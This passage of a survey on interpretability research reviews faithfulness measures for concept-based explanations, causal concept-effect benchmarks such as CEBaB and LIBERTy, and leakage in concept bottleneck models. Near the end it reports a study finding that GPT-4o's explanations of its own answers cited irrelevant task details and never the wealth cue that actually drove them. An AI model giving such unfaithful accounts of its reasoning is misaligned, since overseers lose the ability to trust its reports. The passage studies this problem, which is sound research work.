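ICE rebuilds the activations most accurately but also changes the predictions most, which supports checking predictions directly. On the two faithfulness tests, ICE does much better than ACE on insertion but slightly worse on deletion.

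It is less clear that the penalty explains FACE's lead. Bhusal and colleagues single out a penalty weight of 10⁻⁵ as helpful on ImageNet, but their appendix reports the same KL divergence, 0.302, for that weight and for 10⁻²⁵, which is practically no penalty. A weight of 0.1 raises the divergence to 0.420. The starting values of the factorisation may matter more. For the class "golf", structured starting values gave a deletion score of 0.92, compared with 0.39 for random ones.

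### Rebuilding the output

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, along with a measure of faithfulness that doesn't involve deleting anything. They compressed a photograph's activations into amounts of a few concepts, rebuilt the activations from those amounts, and ran the rest of the network on the result. They then recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same and how much the score of the true class changed. Of the methods they used to compress the activations, principal component analysis did best, matrix factorisation came close and clustering did worst.

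ConceptSHAP, from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, asks whether a set of concepts is complete, meaning sufficient to predict what the model predicts:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable from the concept amounts alone, A_chance is the accuracy of guessing, and A_model is the original model's accuracy. Yeh and colleagues estimate A_concepts by training a two-layer network to rebuild the activations from the amounts, then running the rest of the original model on the rebuilt activations. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Since the model was about 90% accurate and guessing gives 50%, the four concepts alone gave about 89% accuracy.

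They motivate the score with a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of its concepts are present. If each concept is present half the time, knowing all but one of them predicts the output no better than guessing, so a list that omits one has a completeness of 0. A TCAV score may miss these concepts because no single one consistently raises or lowers the output. ConceptSHAP instead divides the completeness among the concepts with Shapley values, which average how much each concept adds to the completeness of every possible subset of the others. With two such concepts, each gets 0.5.

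Completeness is a flawed measure of faithfulness because it compares predictions made from the concepts with the true labels rather than with the model's outputs. Suppose the model is right on 80% of photographs, and predictions made from the concepts are also right on 80% but wrong on different photographs. Completeness is then 1, even though the two sets of predictions disagree on 40% of the photographs. A deeper problem is that completeness measures what information the concepts retain, not whether the model uses them. Enough independent directions, even random ones, can retain all the information in the activations.

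### A surrogate simple enough to do by hand

Kumar and Ahuja propose three requirements for a surrogate measure. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the calculation that a reader must do to get from the explanation to the output. If that calculation takes a trained network, the network itself needs explaining. The surrogate should also use every part of the explanation, including the importances. The distance should cover all of the model's outputs, not only the score of the predicted or true class. By their assessment, the ICE and ConceptSHAP measures meet none of these requirements.

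Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts the score of class i as

ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁pᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂pᵢ₂ + … + αᵢₖpᵢₖ

where each p is the amount of a concept in the photograph and each α is that concept's importance to the class. There is nothing to train. The formula copies the way a network's last layer computes its scores, apart from a constant.

Suppose a photograph has activations (2, 1) and the zebra class has weights (3, 4), so the zebra score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The weights have length 5 and point along the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). The photograph's projection onto that direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which must be multiplied by an importance of 5 to recover the score of 10. This one direction, with an importance of 5, is therefore an exact explanation.

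| Importance in the explanation | SURF's prediction | Prediction after rebuilding the activations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 10 | 10 |
| 1 (wrong) | 2 | 10 |

SURF detects that the explanation's importance is wrong. The ICE measure cannot, because it rebuilds the activations as 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and applies the network's own weights, which gives 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10 whatever importance the explanation contains.

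The rebuilt activations (1.2, 1.6) differ from the original (2, 1), but only in a direction that the zebra weights ignore. Kůr and colleagues found a milder form of this in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The output error is at most the activation error times the largest factor by which the last layer can magnify a difference. In practice it was about a quarter of that limit, so the activation error constrains the output error only loosely.

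SURF reports two distances between the surrogate's predictions and the model's. One is the average absolute error over all the class scores. The other is calculated after converting the scores into probabilities, and is the share of probability, from 0 to 1, that would have to move between classes to make the two predictions match. Kumar and Ahuja use both because a surrogate can get the probabilities nearly right by matching only the top class, while an average over all the scores can hide an error in the top class.

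### Randomising the explanation

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 kinds of object. The first explanation is exact. It gives each class one direction and one importance, taken from the last layer's weights as in the example. The second keeps those directions but replaces the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. The third uses random directions as well. A valid measure should give the exact explanation a perfect score, the second a worse score, and the third the worst.

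Each cell below gives the share of photographs on which the surrogate and the network predicted the same class, followed by the share of misplaced probability.

| Explanation | ICE measure | ConceptSHAP measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100%, 0.00 | 9.0%, 0.87 | 100%, 0.00 |
| Random importances | 100%, 0.00 | 9.0%, 0.87 | 97.5%, 0.86 |
| Random directions and importances | 3.3%, 0.88 | 97.6%, 0.13 | 1.3%, 0.88 |

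The ICE measure stays perfect when the importances are random, for the reason given in the worked example. The ConceptSHAP measure gives the completely random explanation a better score than the exact one. Its added network has about a million coefficients, so it may have learned to classify from the information that the random projections retained. A variant that Kumar and Ahuja trained to match the class scores directly stayed at about 6% throughout. The exact explanation contains everything the class scores depend on, so its 9.0% must be due to a failure of training. The check therefore discredits this way of estimating completeness more than it discredits the definition of completeness, although random directions can also be complete under that definition.

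SURF is the only measure to pass, but the test favors it because the exact explanation is the SURF formula with the right numbers in it. The random importances were also mostly too small. The average error in the true class's score was 83%, which suggests that they were about a sixth of the correct size. The test therefore shows that SURF detects importances on the wrong scale, but is weaker evidence that it detects importances in the wrong proportions.

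The exact explanation is also useless to a person, since it amounts to saying that the network classifies a photograph as a zebra because the photograph contains a lot of the zebra direction. Kumar and Ahuja accept that faithfulness is only half of what matters and recommend reporting SURF alongside a test of interpretability.

### How existing methods score

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. CDISCO finds directions by singular value decomposition. MCD lets a concept occupy several dimensions instead of one, and HU-MCD is a version of MCD that learns from segments of photographs.

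| Method | Average score error | Misplaced probability | Same class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder misplaces about a fifth of the probability. CRAFT's 0.878 is almost the same as the completely random explanation's 0.883, although CRAFT usually picks the right class. They suggest that one reason is that most of these methods learn each class's concepts only from photographs of that class. Concepts learned from zebras therefore describe a photograph of a chair badly, and the surrogate gives the chair a wrong zebra score.

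The ranking changes with the task and the distance measure. On a network that predicts attributes of faces, MCD had a smaller error than the sparse autoencoder. On an older image classifier, VGG11, the sparse autoencoder misplaced the least probability, but its surrogate matched the network's predicted class only 62.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ICE. The paper that introduced HU-MCD used a deletion test to argue that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD, but by SURF's measure this holds only when both use few concepts.

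### Where SURF can mislead

SURF treats a concept's importance as a number to multiply by the amount of the concept present, but CRAFT's Sobol indices measure each concept's share of the variation in the output. Suppose two concepts are present in amounts 2 and 1 and contribute 8 and 2 to a score of 10. The variation in the output divides in proportion to the squares of the contributions, 64 to 4, so the Sobol indices are 0.94 and 0.06. Both indices are correct, but SURF predicts a score of 2 × 0.94 + 1 × 0.06 = 1.94 and counts the difference from 10 as unfaithfulness. According to the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, the benchmark used Sobol indices as CRAFT's importances. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja computed the importances from the network's own weights, which gives them the form SURF needs.

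The comparison is therefore unfair to CRAFT, though scale cannot be CRAFT's only problem. Multiplying all the predicted scores by one constant would not change the ranking of the classes, and CRAFT's ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the network's. Kumar and Ahuja could also reply, correctly, that a reader cannot compute a score from Sobol indices. But requiring this makes SURF a test of whether an explanation works as a linear formula, which is narrower than whether it is faithful.

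SURF also covers only the last layer, as Kumar and Ahuja point out. Earlier in a network, concepts can interact. Suppose the zebra score is 10 if both stripes and hooves are present and 0 otherwise. Adding either concept to a blank leaves the score at 0, so insertion gives the two a total contribution of 0. Removing either one from the pair lowers the score by 10, so deletion gives them a total of 20. No fixed importances predict the right score for every combination. Kůr and colleagues measured a similar effect with an autoencoder that rebuilds activations non-linearly. With 50 concepts, the contributions differed from the rebuilt score by an average of 2.4 for insertion and 4.5 for deletion, compared with practically zero for linear methods.

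Even at the last layer, an explanation can recover every output and still be wrong about what the network uses. A wrong explanation can likewise pass a test with people when stripes and grass always appear together. In the worked example, suppose the first unit responds to stripes, the second responds to savanna, and the savanna unit is exactly half as active as the stripes unit in every test photograph. If the stripes unit has activation a, the zebra score is 3a + 4(a/2) = 5a. An explanation that includes only stripes, with an importance of 5, then predicts every score exactly, although savanna contributes 4 of the 10 points for the photograph with activations (2, 1). If the savanna unit's activation fell to zero in that photograph, the score would drop to 6, but the explanation would still predict 10.

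## Faithfulness as matching the causal effects of concepts

Several research groups have based measures of functional groundedness on changing a concept in the input. They count an explanation as faithful if the importance it gives the concept matches the effect of the change on the output. For example, if removing the savanna from a zebra photograph lowers the classifier's zebra score, an explanation that credits the whole score to stripes is wrong. The hard part is changing the concept properly, and how a benchmark does this affects which explanations look faithful.

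### The concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave this idea a formal definition. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the average effect is

CaCE(C) = E[ f(x) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(x) | do(C = 0) ]

Here f(x) is the classifier's output for an image x, and E is an average over images. The expression do(C = 1) means putting the concept into the image, whatever else the image contains. This can give a different answer from selecting images that already contain the concept.

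Goyal and colleagues show the difference with images of a single coloured bar, which a network classifies as horizontal (0) or vertical (1). In one version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. Repainting a bar did not change the prediction, so the effect of colour was zero. Comparing the green images with the red ones would give a different result. If the two classes are equally common and the network is always right, its average output is 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones. This difference of 0.8 comes entirely from the correlation between colour and orientation in the data. TCAV had a similar error and gave colour the maximum score of 1.0, much as it gave "red" a high score for striped triangles.

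Repainting a bar is simple, but measuring the effect of "male" on a classifier for doctors would require pairing a picture of a male doctor with one of a female doctor in the same clothes and pose. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce such pairs, but warn that the model learns from the same correlated data and may add cars when asked to add bicycles. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) instead generates images using an explicit causal model of the concepts. It can then estimate the probability that a face classifier would still output "young" if the person were old. The answer is a probability because many images fit that description.

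An average effect can also hide individual effects that cancel. If a friendlier waiter raised the predicted rating by one star for half of a set of reviews and lowered it by one star for the other half, the average would be zero. The individual concept effect avoids this by treating each input separately:

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = f(x′) − f(x)

The counterfactual x′ is the input as it would have been if the concept had taken the value c′ instead of c. Classifiers usually output a probability for each class, so the effect is a list of changes in probability, one per class. Measuring this effect doesn't involve changing anything inside the network, unlike measuring the natural indirect effect in GPT-2.

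The phrase "as it would have been" can be read in two ways. Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, but some concepts cause others. For example, an applicant with more education may hold more certificates as a result. The direct effect of education is its effect with the certificates held fixed, while the total effect also includes the effect of the change in certificates. An explanation can match one of these effects without matching the other.

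### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

For text, people can write the counterfactuals. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first large benchmark of this kind for language models. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts: food, service, ambiance or noise. Each concept can be positive, negative or unmentioned. To make the service positive in the toy example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a worker changes the rude waiter to a friendly one and leaves the rest alone. The full collection has 15,089 texts, and five workers gave each one a star rating and labelled its concepts. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the concept had changed as intended.

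Abraham and colleagues then trained the language model BERT to predict the ratings. The table gives the average change in stars when a concept goes from negative to positive.

| Concept | Change in people's ratings | Change in BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

A faithful explanation of BERT has to reproduce the effects in the last column. An explanation that gave service an effect of 0.98 stars would be wrong about BERT, even though that is the effect of service on people's ratings.

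Abraham and colleagues scored each explanation method by the distance between its estimated effect and the observed effect for each pair of reviews. They tested six methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, against a crude baseline, which beat almost all of them. In the rude waiter example, the baseline finds any other review with good food, decor and service, and subtracts the model's output on the original review from its output on the other one.

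This is a poor result for the methods, although the test put some of them at a disadvantage. TCAV and ConceptSHAP ignore the new value of the concept, so they give the same estimate whether the review is edited to make the waiter friendly or to remove any mention of the waiter. TCAV's sensitivities are also not changes in probability, so a distance between the two reflects the difference in units as well as TCAV's errors.

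### Counterfactuals from a known causal model

A crowdworker who edits a restaurant review to describe better service has to guess what the same diner would have written if the service had been better. The diner might also have been kinder about the food. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) removes this guesswork by specifying the whole process that produces the text.

1. The researchers draw a graph of which concepts influence which, and write an equation that computes each concept from its causes and some random noise.
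2. They sample a value for every concept. They also pick a persona, which is a few facts about the writer, and a template, which in two of the three datasets is a narrative outline taken from a real text.
3. GPT-4o writes a text from the concept values, persona and template. The researchers set its temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of words.
4. They change one concept and recompute everything that depends on it, with the same noise as before.
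5. GPT-4o writes the text again from the new values and the same persona and template.
6. The explained model classifies both texts. The difference between its outputs is the reference effect.

In the dataset of job applications, the equation for education is

education = round( 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise )

with the result limited to the range from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). The codes are 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, 2 for a white applicant, and 1 for the middle age group. With an invented noise value of 0.2, a white woman in that group gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 = 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing her gender gives 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 = 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's. Another equation makes certificates depend on education and experience, so the man may gain those as well. GPT-4o then writes a statement for a man with a master's degree and certificates. The effect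 that LIBERTy attributes to gender is therefore a total effect, which includes the effects of the degree and the certificates.

| Dataset | Text | What the explained model predicts | Concepts that can change | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 7, such as gender and department | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 symptoms | 932 |
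| CV screening | Personal statement | One of three grades of applicant | 8, such as race and education | 998 |

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the generated texts, and gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. They tested eight explanation methods from four families:

- **Counterfactual generation.** Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, edits the text to change the concept.
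- **Matching.** Five methods search a set of existing texts for the ones most similar to the original that already have the new concept value. They differ in how they measure similarity.
- **Linear erasure.** A method called LEACE removes all the information about a concept that a linear classifier could find in the model's activations, and records how the output changes.
- **Concept attribution.** ConceptSHAP, applied here to directions found by TCAV, explains a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, not for single texts.

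### Getting the sizes right and getting the order right

LIBERTy scores explanations in two ways. One is error distance, the average of three distances used in CEBaB, where zero is a perfect score. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the estimated and reference effects, the norm difference compares only their sizes, and Euclidean distance compares both.

Order-faithfulness uses only the ranking of effects. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, had proposed it as a minimum requirement: a method should rank one change above another exactly when its true effect is larger. Toker and colleagues turned this into a score. For two changes to the same text, with reference effects e₁ and e₂ and estimates m₁ and m₂,

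OF = share of classes for which e₁ − e₂ and m₁ − m₂ have the same sign

Suppose a model's probabilities for two classes are (0.7, 0.3). Changing one concept moves them to (0.4, 0.6), and changing another moves them to (0.6, 0.4).

| | Effect of the first change | Effect of the second change | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (−0.30, +0.30) | (−0.10, +0.10) | – | – |
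| Method A | (−0.10, +0.10) | (−0.05, +0.05) | 0.12 | 1 |
| Method B | (−0.10, +0.10) | (−0.15, +0.15) | 0.12 | 0 |

Method A underestimates both effects but ranks them correctly. For the first class, the difference between the effects is −0.30 − (−0.10) = −0.20 in the reference and −0.05 under A, so the signs agree, as they do for the second class. Method B has the same average error but reverses the order, so it would mislead someone who wants to know whether a hiring model gives more weight to gender or to experience, while A would give the right answer. Order-faithfulness also allows a fairer comparison with methods like TCAV, whose scores are on a different scale.

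Gat and colleagues proved that explanations from approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful in expectation, whereas a hidden common cause can always mislead a method that uses only observed data. The first result assumes that the approximations give the same average output as the real change would, which is not guaranteed for edits written by a language model. *TimeSAE* (2026) makes a similar condition explicit for time-series models, stating that counterfactuals from a sparse autoencoder preserve the order of effects if their approximation error is bounded.

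### A ranking that reverses

The averages for explanations of single texts were as follows.

| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with DeBERTa fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
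| Matching with DeBERTa, not fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear erasure | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The figures for linear erasure cover only disease detection and the three trained models, because erasing a concept makes sense for a symptom but not for a person's age. On the same dataset and models, the language model's counterfactuals average 0.59 and 0.47, only slightly better than linear erasure. Guessing the signs at random would give an order-faithfulness of about 0.5, so neither method does better than chance on average. Individual scores vary widely, however. The language model's counterfactuals score 0.71 for DeBERTa on workplace violence and 0.10 for Llama on disease detection. A score as low as 0.10 may come from ties, since an edit that leaves the output unchanged can produce a difference of zero, which matches neither sign.

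The ranking was reversed on CEBaB. Gat and colleagues found average errors of 0.28 to 0.32 for counterfactuals written by language models, compared with 0.52 for the best matching method and 0.58 for matching on concept values. The sizes of the errors can't be compared between benchmarks, but the rankings can. The matching methods also rank differently on the two benchmarks. On CEBaB, an encoder fine-tuned to predict star ratings did no better than choosing matches at random, with both at 0.66, whereas a fine-tuned encoder is clearly the best on LIBERTy. Neither benchmark is an obvious standard, since the source of the reference can determine which method ranks first.

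Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to imitation. Crowdworkers and language models both make small edits to an existing text, so a language model scores well on CEBaB by editing as a person would. In LIBERTy, the reference follows the causal model, which the editing model isn't given. When Gemini changes an applicant's gender to male, nothing leads it to add a master's degree. Matching can capture such effects because its candidates come from the same process as the reference, in which men have more education on average.

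The explanation is plausible for CVs but incomplete. Among the symptoms in the disease data, only light sensitivity and nasal congestion influence another symptom, headache. Editing a symptom therefore has few effects on other symptoms that the language model could miss, but its counterfactuals do worse on this dataset than on the other two. Text length may matter, since LIBERTy's texts average over 300 words and CEBaB's reviews are short. The method of rewriting may also matter, since GPT-4o rewrites the whole post for the reference, while an edit leaves most of the wording unchanged. The choice of prompt matters less. In a comparison on CVs, the prompt that Toker and colleagues used in their main experiments had an error of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for a prompt that listed all the concepts and had Gemini select which to adjust.

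The winning method searches for matches with a fine-tuned DeBERTa, which gives it an advantage when the explained model is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. It does best in that case, with an error of 0.16 and an order-faithfulness of 0.88. For GPT-4o, its error is 0.48 and its order-faithfulness is 0.70, barely better than the 0.52 and 0.68 from matching on concept probabilities.

Toker and colleagues also tested whether methods rank concepts correctly over a whole dataset. Fine-tuned matching again did best, while ConceptSHAP ordered only 33% to 45% of concept pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from a random ranking. But even fine-tuned matching made a serious error. When GPT-4o screened CVs, the three concepts with the largest effects were work experience, education and race, but fine-tuned matching ranked education, work experience and age highest, so someone using it to audit the system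 for racial bias would have been falsely reassured.

### Doubts about the reference

The texts in LIBERTy are synthetic, and people may express the same concepts differently. Toker and colleagues reply that models increasingly read text written by other models. They add that 13 annotators found the texts fluent and the counterfactuals plausible, rating plausibility 4.44 out of 5 on average. The annotators could find or infer 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 84.7% in the CVs. The lower figure is more worrying, because changing a concept that the text does not express is a weak test.

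Rewriting can also change more than it should. In one published pair, changing an applicant's socioeconomic background from low to medium also adds a mention of opportunities to lead teams. A screening model might score the applicant higher because of that addition rather than the background. *RATE* (2024) found the same problem when using language models' rewrites to test reward models, which score texts for use in training. After a text was rewritten to change its sentiment and then rewritten back, the scores did not return to their original values. RATE therefore compares texts rewritten once with texts rewritten twice, so that both contain side effects of rewriting. Toker and colleagues could reply that GPT-4o is part of their data-generating process, so its side effects belong to the reference by definition. This keeps the reference exact, but it gives "the effect of socioeconomic background"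 a meaning that few readers would expect. They call their counterfactuals "silver" instead of gold because the process is artificial.

The designers also chose the causal model. Its equation for education codes race as a number from 0 to 3, with higher numbers leading to more schooling, which is a crude way to represent a statistical pattern in the United States. Toker and colleagues answer that faithfulness concerns the explained model, not the world, so an explanation should describe how GPT-4o responds to a synthetic CV whether or not the CV is realistic. They are right that this makes the reference effects correct, but the ranking of methods could still depend on the graph, since a graph where concepts have more downstream effects favours methods that can detect them.

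The causal graph also affects how to interpret a measured effect. Toker and colleagues conclude that Llama and GPT-4o are less sensitive to demographic concepts than the trained models, probably because their developers trained them to be. On CVs, changing gender shifts GPT-4o's probabilities by a total of 0.21, compared with 0.36 to 0.43 for the trained models. For workplace violence, however, changing a nurse's race shifts GPT-4o's probabilities by 0.72, more than for any other model and more than the true effect of 0.48 in the causal model. In that graph, race influences the nurse's department, and GPT-4o responds strongly to department (1.20). GPT-4o may therefore be responding to the psychiatric ward rather than to race, and only measuring the direct effect of race could tell which.

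All five explained models are well behind those in use in late 2026, which limits what we can conclude from the results about current models. The method still applies, because the pairs of texts don't depend on the model that classifies them. Anyone can run a newer model on the same pairs and compute new reference effects.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that changing one concept at a time is a limitation of the whole approach because it misses interactions between concepts. If either dizziness or sensitivity to light is enough for a diagnosis of migraine, removing one of them from a post that mentions both has no effect. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of concepts with the reasons that language models give for their own answers. For a question about which of two men was incompetent, GPT-4o's explanations always cited the tasks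 the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. Effects this far apart are good evidence of an unfaithful explanation. But Matton and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their method, which can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

Even a perfect set of concept effects would describe only how outputs respond to inputs, and two models could respond identically but compute their answers in different ways. Toker and colleagues set out to compare explanation methods, not to reveal how language models represent concepts. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) aim to recover a model's high-level inference, which they argue concept effects do not do. Using LIBERTy's disease data among other datasets, they have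 a language model name the concepts it perceives in each text and state which diagnoses each one supports. The model then writes thousands of counterfactual variations, and an algorithm infers a graph of how the perceived concepts influence one another and the prediction.

The graph contains intermediate steps that a list of effects lacks, such as one perceived symptom influencing another. But the graph comes from the model's inputs and outputs. Those outputs include the model's reports of what it perceives, which may not match what it computes. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues also have no true graph to compare theirs with, so they can check only whether their graph is stable and whether the concepts it identifies as causes are good predictors.

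## Models built to reason through named concepts

Concept effects don't show how a model computes its output, so some researchers build models that can reach an output only through named concepts. The explanation is then a list of the concept values the model computed along the way.

### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues set out the standard design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One network, g, turns an image x into a score for each concept. A second, f, computes the output from those scores alone, so the output is f(g(x)). They tried this on knee x-rays, which the model grades for arthritis using ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

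There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels and f learns to predict the output from the true labels. In sequential training, f learns from g's scores instead. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

task error + λ × concept error

which lets g change its scores to help f. On the birds, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of species and the independent one 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. All three kinds of bottleneck got only about 3% of the concepts wrong.

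The argument for calling such a model grounded by construction is that f receives only the scores, so they are a complete account of what f used. For the birds, f is a single linear layer, so a concept's contribution to a species is its score times a weight, and nobody needs to estimate its importance afterwards. But calling the model grounded also assumes that a score for "has stripes" reflects only whether the animal has stripes, which the design does nothing to ensure.

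### How a class can hide in a concept score

A concept's score can carry information other than the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model gives "has stripes" a score of 0.91 for every tiger and 0.93 for every zebra. A reader sees "striped" both times, but the next layer can compute 1,000 × (score − 0.92), which is −10 for tigers and +10 for zebras, and tell the two apart perfectly. The explanation "zebra, because it has stripes" then leaves out the real reason, which is whatever in the photograph produced the difference of 0.02, possibly the grass.

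*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the problem using information theory. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it keeps no other information. Training on concept labels rewards sufficiency but not minimality. If an image has stripes, scores of 0.91 and 0.93 for "stripes" are both nearly correct, so the difference between them can carry other information.

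Joint training makes leakage worse by rewarding scores that help f, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also happens without joint training. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images and trained g to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The correct answer was always no, so the labels carried no information. A second network could still use the scores to tell odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, because the scores reflected how much each digit resembled a four or a five.

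The second experiment left out a concept that the task required. The output depended on whether at least two of three independent properties were present, but the model had labels for only two of them. A model using only the two true labels could reach an AUC of at most 0.875. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third property. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not reliably help, because the unit often failed to learn it.

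Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, also looked for leakage in models that classify the bird photographs. Classifiers given the human-annotated concept labels for each photograph identified the species only 37.5% of the time, whereas published bottleneck models exceed 70%. Leakage may not account for the whole difference. A single crowdworker labelled each photograph, so the labels contain mistakes, and a model's concept score can legitimately reflect how curved a beak is when the label is just "curved".

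To find the source of the extra accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues restricted how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores.

| What each score can draw on | Concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
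| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Going from the whole image to the largest patches lowered concept accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29 points. Most of the species information in the whole-image scores therefore seems to come from outside the patch where a person would look for the concept, although changing the network may have altered more than its field of view. Joint training of the version with 33-pixel patches raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

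The high concept accuracy on CUB is suspicious. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the labels by majority vote, giving every photograph of a species the same labels, even for parts that are out of view. The crowdworkers' labels for individual photographs match these shared labels only about 82% of the time. A model that gets 97% of the shared labels right has probably recognised the species first and inferred the concepts from it, whereas the explanation implies that it inferred the species from the concepts.

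### Putting a number on leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a concept's score reveals about the class than its true value does. For a concept with true value c and score ĉ, and a class y, the concepts-task leakage is

CTL = max( 0, [ I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y) ] / H(y) )

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, and I is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. With equal numbers of tigers and zebras, the uncertainty is one bit. The true value of "has stripes" is the same for both animals, so knowing it doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Knowing the score eliminates the uncertainty, so CTL is 1. A companion measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), applies the same comparison to the information that concepts carry about one another.

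These measures detect differences that accuracy misses. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, and both predicted every concept and class correctly. When they replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, one model still classified every image correctly, while the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The second model had a higher CTL. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

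Other papers estimate the same excess differently. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well the learned and true concepts predict the class, starting with the concepts least related to it. In its example of leakage, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict "male". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tests an information-based measure on synthetic data with known leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

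A low leakage score can also be meaningless. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both of Parisini and colleagues' measures for four designs, each trained once:

| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model's concepts appear to carry the least extra information because the model predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. Encoding extra information in them would not improve its class predictions.

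### Correcting a concept by hand

A more direct test is to change a concept score and watch the output. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can set the bone spur score to "absent" and run f again. Koh and colleagues simulated this with the true labels. Correcting just two concepts reduced the error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint model with a small λ, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error.

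Correcting a concept score can do harm. In the tiger example, an expert might raise the stripes score from 0.91 to 1, since the tiger does have stripes. The next layer then computes 1,000 × (1 − 0.92) = 80, and the model classifies the tiger as a zebra with high confidence.

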